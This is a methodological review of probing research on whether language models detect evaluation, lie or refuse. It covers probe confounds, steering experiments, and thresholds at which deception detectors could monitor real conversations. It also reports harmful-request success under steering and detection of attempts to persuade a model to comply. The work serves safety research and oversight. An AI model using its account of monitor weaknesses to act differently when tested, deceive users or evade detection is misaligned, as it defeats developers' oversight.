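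The standard probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user messages. It read the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. A second probe was trained on all four groups, which Devbunova calls paired training. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24, with two hypothetical detectors for comparison.

| | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | MuTual lines (evaluation) | User messages (deployment) | Rewritten messages (deployment) |
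|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Perfect detector of evaluation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect detector of benchmark format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe detects benchmark format almost perfectly. With each group weighted equally, it identified the format correctly 98% of the time and the context 51% of the time, which is about chance. The results were nearly the same at every layer Devbunova tested. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages to sound academic but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout and not to formal language.

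### Whether the labels are right

The labels record where a text came from, which may be impossible to infer from the text itself. A rewritten message counts as deployment because a user wrote the original, but the model receives only a question with four options, and such questions often come from tests. A model that understood what tests are, and used layout as evidence, would disagree with the labels in the same way the probe does. The 94.5% therefore shows only that the standard probe is no better evidence of awareness than a check for benchmark format would be. It does not show that the model lacks evaluation awareness, and Devbunova does not claim that it does.

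The casual evaluations have the opposite problem. MuTual tests reasoning about whole dialogues, but these prompts contain only the first line. A line like "Have you booked the table yet?" does not test anything by itself, so a model could reasonably treat it as ordinary conversation. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation.

Evaluation awareness may also depend more on format in some models than in others. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts came from an evaluation and had them explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details such as made-up websites. In models with about 12 billion, the share was around 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working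 out the purpose of the prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, but an analysis of the models' internal gradients shows the same trend. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the evaluation signal in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and 45% in the larger. It may make little sense to look for evaluation awareness apart from format in the smallest models, because hardly any of the signal would remain. A probe's failure in an 8-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, which discusses in words the possibility that it is being tested.

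### Does the repaired probe recognise evaluations or datasets?

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups "successfully learns the underlying concept". However, all of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts originally came from ShareGPT. The casual evaluations all came from MuTual. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same pooled data, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the datasets would have done equally well.

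The probe could have predicted the label from cues such as prompt length or writing style. The length matching did not cover the MuTual lines, so they are shorter than the user messages, and a short casual prompt was usually an evaluation. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluations, so its style could have revealed the label.

One might think that a linear probe is too simple to use one cue for casual prompts and another for benchmark prompts. But suppose that the prompts in each group have similar activations, with an average of $\mu_k$ for group $k$. The probe then needs weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

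$$w \cdot \mu_k + b = y_k \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment. That is four equations with thousands of adjustable weights. They have a solution for any choice of labels unless the four averages lie in one plane, so the probe could succeed even if the model had no general representation of evaluation.

An easy first check is to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and user messages in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. If the model represented context and format as two independent directions, the averages of the four groups would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If a probe learned the meaningless grouping as easily as the real one, the repaired probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it had found a concept.

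Devbunova also tried the repaired probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. It classified none of the 920 prompts as evaluation. A general evaluation detector should presumably have flagged some of them, whereas a probe that had learned what chatbot requests look like would have grouped them with the ShareGPT messages. But a harmful request with no context could also come from a real user, so this result has the same problem with labels as the others.

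To settle the question, researchers would need to test the probe on sources it had never seen:

1. Collect prompts for each of the four groups from several datasets, and keep at least one whole dataset per group out of training.
2. Rewrite benchmark questions as casual messages, so that the same content appears in both formats under the evaluation label, as it already does for deployment.
3. Have the same language model rewrite prompts under both labels, and match lengths across all four groups.
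4. Include some prompts where the model has real evidence about its situation, such as the same request inside a plausible company's files and inside an obvious test harness.

If the probe still separated evaluation from deployment in both formats, it could not be relying on the particular datasets. If its accuracy fell to about 50%, it had probably learned to recognise the datasets. Probes for deception need the same check.

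Heidari and colleagues came closer to this design. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but described it differently, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested the probes on real user messages and on MASK, an honesty benchmark, neither of which was a source for the pairs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random evaluation prompt as more evaluation-like than a random deployment prompt. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters).

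The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction represents layout. But the test prompts differed in topic, style and length, so a direction that responded to any of these could have scored well. Nobody has yet combined matched training pairs with a crossed set of test prompts from several new sources.

### Thirty-seven models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using Devbunova's prompts as one of several measures. They first asked each model whether each of 500 conversations came from an evaluation or from deployment. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

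On the prompts that cross context with format, the best AUROC was 0.622. That score belongs to a different model, Gemma3-1B-Instruct, so the drop from 0.714 to 0.622 did not happen in any single model. Within the same model, the drop was often larger:

| Model | Conversations | Crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking) | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B (non-thinking) | 0.667 | 0.541 |
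| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

A pure format detector would score about 0.5 on the crossed prompts, so these results fit Nayan and colleagues' view that most of the models' apparent awareness is sensitivity to format. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the first task used whole conversations, while the second used single prompts and inherited the doubtful labels. Oddly, a model with 1 billion parameters scored highest on the crossed prompts, although models of that size were near chance on the conversations. Models may therefore be able to score well on the crossed prompts without awareness, for example by detecting that the MuTual lines are short.

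The conversation task is also impure. Within a model family, training to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Nayan and colleagues conclude that this training is the main source of evaluation awareness. But the training also makes models better at answering questions, and the task is to answer a question about a conversation. To separate this ability from evaluation awareness, researchers could ask the same models a different question about the same conversations, such as whether the user is a student, and check whether AUROC improves by as much.

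### Probes that survive rewriting

Nayan and colleagues also report that a model can still distinguish evaluation from deployment internally when its answers no longer reflect the distinction. They asked Gemma2-9B-Instruct a set of questions about whether it was under its developer's oversight. As they reworded the questions, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

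Each of these rewrites added the same passage to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a fixed data format or a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing. The probe could therefore still use whatever had distinguished the evaluation questions from the deployment questions. The experiment shows that the added text disrupted the model's answers more than its activations, but it is a much weaker test of format than Devbunova's, which changed the layout of one group to match the other.

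Probes did much worse on the crossed prompts. Nayan and colleagues tested ten Gemma models, and the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. This was still better than the models' own answers, but the researchers picked the best layer after seeing how every layer performed. The average over all layers and models was 0.51. Since the best layers were well above chance, others must have been below it, so the same direction pointed towards evaluation in one layer and towards deployment in another.

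### What steering changed

The direction a probe finds might not affect the model's behavior. To test this, Nayan and colleagues added one such direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering at a single layer had had almost no effect in three other models. The table shows how often the steered model classified the 500 conversations as evaluations.

| Steering | Evaluation conversations | Deployment conversations | AUROC |
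|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
| Towards evaluation | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random direction, same strength | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |
| Towards deployment | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random direction, reversed | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |

Steering towards evaluation made the model say "evaluation" more often, especially about deployment conversations. But reversing the random direction raised the rates for both kinds of conversation nearly as much, so the rise is weak evidence that the probe's direction is specific to evaluation. Steering towards deployment gives better evidence, because it lowered the two rates by 27 and 21 points, while the random direction lowered neither by more than 10. However, the reversed random direction reduced AUROC almost as much as steering towards deployment did. The paper's summary that random controls reproduced none of the effects is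 therefore too strong. A comparison with many random directions would show how unusual the probe's direction is.

The effects on safety are more puzzling. Steering towards evaluation raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards deployment lowered it. Another experiment varied the wording of harmful requests to 35 models. Telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and telling it the situation was real lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

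If all these interventions acted on one internal belief about being tested, the two sentences should have had opposite effects, and steering towards evaluation should have worked like the sentence about a grader, but neither happened. The steering result comes from one model and the wording results are averages, so Llama might be an exception. Both sentences may also have made the request seem more serious, and the steering direction may carry more than information about evaluation.

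### Several constructs, unreliable measures, or both

Nayan and colleagues calculated six scores for each model, including recognition of evaluation conversations, performance on the crossed prompts, the best probe's AUROC, and how much the wording of a harmful request changed the model's behaviour. They tested convergent validity by checking whether the scores correlated across models, as they should if all six measured one ability. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising evaluations changed their behaviour less when the wording changed (−0.79). Recognition of evaluation conversations correlated −0.18 with performance on the crossed prompts and −0.11 with the probe's AUROC. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three separate traits.

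With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest relationship could easily go unnoticed, though a strong one probably would not. The 95% intervals run from roughly −0.50 to 0.18 for the correlation of −0.18 and from −0.44 to 0.24 for the correlation of −0.11.

Unreliable scores could also hide a relationship, as they did for some of the tests of executive function. Nayan and colleagues do not report how closely the scores agree across repeated measurements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an AUROC of 0.644 on the conversations in one part of the paper and 0.676 in another, a sizeable difference when the best model is only 0.21 above chance.

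The one strong correlation puts a limit on this explanation. Unless the errors in the two scores are related, their reliabilities, $r_1$ and $r_2$, must be high enough to allow it:

$$0.79 \le \sqrt{r_1 r_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_1 r_2 \ge 0.62$$

Neither reliability can exceed 1, so each must be at least about 0.62. The conversation score is therefore reasonably reliable, and noise in it cannot be the main reason it doesn't correlate with the others. Noise is more likely to be a problem in the other scores. Most models are close to chance on the crossed prompts, which leaves few real differences to measure, and choosing the best of dozens of layers makes the probe's score depend partly on luck.

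Heidari and colleagues compared measures within each model instead of across models. They gave six models 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark and had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The correlation between this rating and the probe's score was below 0.19 in every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no better than the one for random directions.

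However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses got a rating of 0. If a share $p$ of responses gets any other rating, then even a probe that ranked all of those responses first could reach a rank correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The maximum is about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where $p$ was 6.1%, and about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where $p$ was 0.17%. The study therefore could not have found a strong relationship in Nemotron3-49B even if one existed. Steering gives some reason to think that the two are connected. In three of the four steered models, pushing activations towards evaluation raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. But since the direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators, steering may just make the model more likely to bring up the topic.

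There are good reasons to expect several constructs even without these correlations. A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, and it may suspect a test without changing what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment and its propensity to do so as separate questions. The 96% for Claude Mythos 5.2 concerns propensity, while the AUROCs in the 37-model study mostly concern ability.

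The answer is probably both. The conversation score is reliable enough to show that it measures something different from the crossed prompts and the probes, but those other measures have weaknesses, so we can't tell what they measure. The data do not establish that there are three traits, because most of the proposed traits have only one measure each. As Campbell and Fiske pointed out, a difference between two such measures could come from the traits or from the methods. To test whether the three traits are distinct, researchers would need to measure recognition when asked, unprompted suspicion and changes in behaviour with at least two methods each, and repeat every measurement on new prompts to check its reliability.

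## Deception and refusal: whether findings carry over from the examples used to obtain them

A model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney has made a false statement, perhaps by mistake. If it represents Canberra as the capital and says Sydney anyway, researchers usually call the statement a lie, because the model represents it as false. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request also says things it would normally deny, but it misleads nobody. An assistant selling a used car can mislead the buyer without saying anything false, by praising the new tyres and not mentioning the failing brakes.

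People call all four of these deception, but a probe that detects one may not detect another. Distinguishing a lie from a mistake also requires some measure of what the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

### What the usual training pair can separate

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it as follows:

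1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in half the examples and a deceptive person in the other half.
2. Insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both halves, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
3. Discard the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe cannot use whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train the probe to predict which instruction the model received.

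| Meaning of deception | Does it differ between the two halves? |
|---|---|
| A false statement | No, because the statements are the same |
| A statement the model represents as false | No, for the same reason |
| Role-play on instruction | Yes, because the model has a different role in each half |
| Intent to mislead | Perhaps, if the instruction creates one |

The probe's training data does not distinguish an intent to mislead from an instruction to play a deceptive person. The probe may still pick up something more general, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

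The instruction is an imperfect label even when the model writes its own replies, because it may disobey. If $d_h$ and $d_d$ are the rates at which it lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction, and both instructions are equally common, the label is right about lying in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of cases, as Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out. For a model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the share is 80%. The other 20% are truthful replies with the label "deceptive".

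### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They made instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tried the resulting probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The usual honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| The one probe that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 |
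| The best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is biased upward, because the researchers picked the best probe after seeing the scores. Still, the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice was not just luck. The largest gain was on questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697.

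In another test, the researchers used new wording to prompt the model to carry out each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 kinds expected by chance, and it beat the usual probe for 12. For several kinds, many of the other probes also did well. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so these six probes mostly measure the same thing.

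It remains unclear what the probes detect. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for the replies explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But the same facts appear under both instructions, so the choice of facts was unlikely to affect performance much, and a probe that detected only instructions would also depend heavily on which instructions were used. The test on 16 kinds doesn't rule this out, because the model deceived on instruction there too.

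In one case, the usual probe classified a truthful answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe for overt lies classified the answer correctly. The usual probe also flagged a good deal of innocent fiction as deceptive.

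### Deception without an instruction

A model that deceives users in deployment will usually do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to omit something. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged its behavior.

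| Trained on | Tested on | Honest or deceptive (balanced accuracy) | Fabrications recognised | Omissions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 92.5% | 77.1% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 16.4% | 39.3% |

The distinction between honest and deceptive carried over fairly well in both directions, although the 89.3% comes from the best combination of token positions. The distinction between fabrication and omission did not carry over from instructed to spontaneous deception. This would happen if the classifier had learned to distinguish instructions to fabricate from instructions to omit, because the spontaneous prompts contain neither. The perfect scores in the top row are therefore weak evidence of what the classifier measures.

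The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for unrelated ones in this model.) Steering also worked across the two situations. The model had fabricated in a small number of spontaneous scenarios. Subtracting the instructed direction made it honest in 97% of them, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so in 86%, compared with an average of 35% for random directions.

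Luikham took these steering directions from the last token of the prompt. A probe trained at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception (53% accuracy). The best position for changing the behaviour was therefore not the best for detecting it, so a successful intervention does not show that a probe will work at the same position, or vice versa. The study covers one model and uses scenarios written by another language model.

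### Eight probes and a flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the beliefs of the model's normal assistant persona or those of a character it is playing. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say, even if it fits the character. This is a choice about safety, since a user may be misinformed either way, and it deliberately puts role-play and lying in the same class.

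The researchers had three models answer yes-or-no questions as themselves and as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

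They also built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In the second, the character privately holds a false belief. In the third, truth conflicts with obedience. For example, the model is asked to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

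| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
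| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the test of obedience. The eighth, which starts from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on that test but only 0.196 when each answer followed its own prompt.

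von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that obedience and truth pointed in opposite directions. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove exactly those confusions. The 0.976 is more impressive because no character appeared in the training data. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

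The new probe is good evidence that a model's activations distinguish true from false statements even while the model plays a character who believes the opposite, but it does not show that the model distinguishes lying from being wrong. The researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so every false answer in the data contradicted the assistant's belief, and there were no honest mistakes to compare with lies.

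### When two labels are the same

Jayabahu worked out what happens when truth and something else always coincide in the training examples. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either. The IOI templates have the same flaw, because two different rules predict "Mary" on all of them.

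With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison behind the AUROC, so any value $a$ becomes $1-a$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals the wrong value on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. A score this close to zero means the probe almost perfectly identified the required answer, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

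Testing a probe on more examples like those it was trained on does not show whether it will work on other kinds. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were each 100% accurate on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals in place of the allies.

The second Gemma probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage comes from separating the labels. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. When the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which is harder to explain by copying. But no model in that version of the game deceived rivals reliably.

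A model does not necessarily use a value that a probe can read from its activations. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made it truthful in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught deceiving anyone.

### Where transfer succeeds

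In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and they had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two, with 12 facts per subject. The probes had clearly not just memorised facts about capitals. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, and Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned this difference. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits that explanation, since a difference in wording is already present in the earliest layers.

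Other results in *Rift* depend less on the template. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, the mean AUROC was 0.821, which is lower than 1.000 but better evidence of a general signal. In a bluffing game where two models invented their own lies, a measure of activation complexity was higher for the lie than for the truthful answer in all 35 pairs.

Nyoma also separated lying from being wrong. One GPT-2 model learned to answer wrongly after a trigger word and correctly otherwise. Another learned only the wrong answers. The same measure was more than twice as high in the first model, although both gave the same false replies. Most deception studies lack this valuable control, but it is incomplete because only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, which could itself have affected the activations.

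Al Zami and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. They recorded each model's average activations while it played deceptive characters and while it played honest ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The directions for Mistral and Gemma also beat such probes, by 0.094 and 0.175, but the one for Qwen did worse by 0.106.

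The gains are real, but they may not come from deception. With the hardest dataset left out, a direction from flattering and unflattering characters, none of them deceptive, did slightly better in Llama than the deception direction (0.936 against 0.917). In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 there.

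Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest denials with the same wording, such as "I do not know the answer." They also built a second direction, meant to capture the model's knowledge, by inserting the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer. This pair varies whether the statement is false given what the model knows, which the usual training pair does not.

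| Model | Best direction from characters | Direction from knowledge | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction outperformed random directions in three models, but the margin in Qwen was narrow and the Gemma comparison included only 34 lies. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a probe can separate a lie from an identical honest statement. However, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in topic could explain part of the result.

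### Refusing a request and recognising harm

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and reported that a single direction mediates refusal. Models normally refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so this comparison cannot show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or both.

A model's mistakes can help separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined harmless requests that models refused and harmful ones that they accepted. The activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, but those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model refused.

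The researchers then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal mostly left it at "No". This shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that steering towards refusal left the model's judgement unchanged, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, and the steering could have made the word more likely for that reason.

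How separate the two are depends on where one looks:

- *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal were closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and furthest apart in late layers.
- In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer (a cosine of at most 0.10). The model detected harm in a form common to several languages but refused unevenly across them.
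- *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) patched progressively more of the moral content in an OLMo model's activations. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off after the single direction for harm. The pattern differed between model families.

*HARC* and the multilingual study disagree about the middle layers, possibly because they use different models or because they use different definitions. One compares two directions, while the other compares a direction with a change during refusal. In either case, the claim that "the model represents refusal separately from harm" is incomplete unless it specifies a layer and a token position.

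Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal from four benchmarks, including requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found some features common to many categories and others specific to one style of refusal. They conclude that the directions differ more in how the model refuses than in whether it refuses.

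Their measurements also allow a check in the spirit of Campbell and Fiske, with the reason for refusing as the trait and the benchmark as the method:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Safety in CoCoNot and the four categories of unsafe request in SorryBench | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Safety in CoCoNot and safety in WildGuardMix | 0.66 |
| Safety in CoCoNot and CoCoNot's four other reasons | 0.55 to 0.72 |
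| Safety in WildGuardMix and CoCoNot's four other reasons | 0.13 to 0.31 |

The first row is encouraging because directions for unsafe requests agree across two benchmarks. But CoCoNot's safety direction is about as close to CoCoNot's directions for unrelated refusal reasons as it is to WildGuardMix's safety direction. Some of the similarity among CoCoNot's directions must therefore come from the benchmark, perhaps from its style or from the harmless prompts used for comparison. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether a model ought to decline them, so the directions may represent the kind of request rather than the refusal.

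### A refusal feature and the text that produced it

Features also depend on the text used to find them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example of a failure is a refusal feature from chat data that did not generalise to web text. The original report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, describes a slightly different experiment from 2024. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on web text and another on chat data, then tried to reconstruct Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat's refusal direction from each autoencoder's features. The chat features reconstructed it well, but the web-text features did badly.

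It took more than 32 web-text features to reconstruct the direction better than a single chat feature did. The chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest web-text feature responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent talk about harm in general. Web pages contain plenty of such talk but few requests that a chatbot would refuse.

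The experiment used one small model and one autoencoder per dataset. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* later found a similar problem with another ability, recognising whether a question can be answered. Features from Gemma 2 that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. The absence of a refusal feature from a list may therefore be due more to the text used to train the autoencoder than to the model.

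### Tracing what drives a probe

A probe's score does not show which parts of the prompt or the model produced it. To find out, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) adapted circuit tracing in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replaced a model's MLP blocks with transcoders, networks that approximate each block's output with a small number of active features. They then traced these features forward to the probe's score instead of to the next token, as researchers normally do.

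They then removed either the features that mattered only to the probe or those that mattered only to the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features cut the score of a toxicity probe from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features always changed the next token and hardly affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

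Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate mechanisms. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to, because they sorted the features by estimated influence before removing them. Removing features chosen for having no traced influence on the probe should not affect it much, so the result mostly confirms that the tracing was accurate. Removing the features that mattered to both knowing and saying lowered the truthfulness score the most, by 38.9.

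Tracing is more useful for finding out what a probe depends on. One of the main features behind the truthfulness probe responded to the names of cities and countries, because many of the false statements in its dataset were about places, such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". That is a good reason to doubt the probe on other subjects, and it was found without collecting new test sets. Palit and colleagues did not study deception, but the same method could show whether a deception probe's score comes from the word "deceptive" in the instruction or from features that respond to the statement itself.

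### Using a probe on real conversations

A probe with a high AUROC can still fail to detect lies at a low false-positive rate. In Llama, a probe built from the usual instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.936 on the false denials of knowledge. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, it detected none of the 139 false denials.

Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each dataset, so that the detectors flagged 1% of its honest answers. The best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, 100,000 replies would contain 100 lies. The detector would catch 47 of them and also flag 999 honest replies, so only about one in 22 flagged replies would be a lie. Developers could still use it to choose conversations for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a model had lied.

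The same researchers fixed their method in advance and then tested it on eight new datasets from a lie-detection contest, which is the kind of test a claim about deployment needs. The combination of their two directions averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. The direction from characters alone would have come 11th, and a probe trained on the usual instruction pairs would have come 5th, with 0.784. Training on instruction pairs therefore remains competitive, even though the labels are ambiguous. But the contest used models that people had trained or prompted to lie, and the results may not hold for a model that deceives users without anyone having trained or prompted it to.

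For refusal, the 2025 study used the model's internal signal of harm to detect unsafe requests. On attempts to persuade Qwen2 to comply, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Such a detector can be useful even before anyone knows how the model computes harm. The result covers known kinds of attack, so developers would still need to test the detector on attacks that appear after they set its threshold.

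## Deciding how strong a claim the evidence allows

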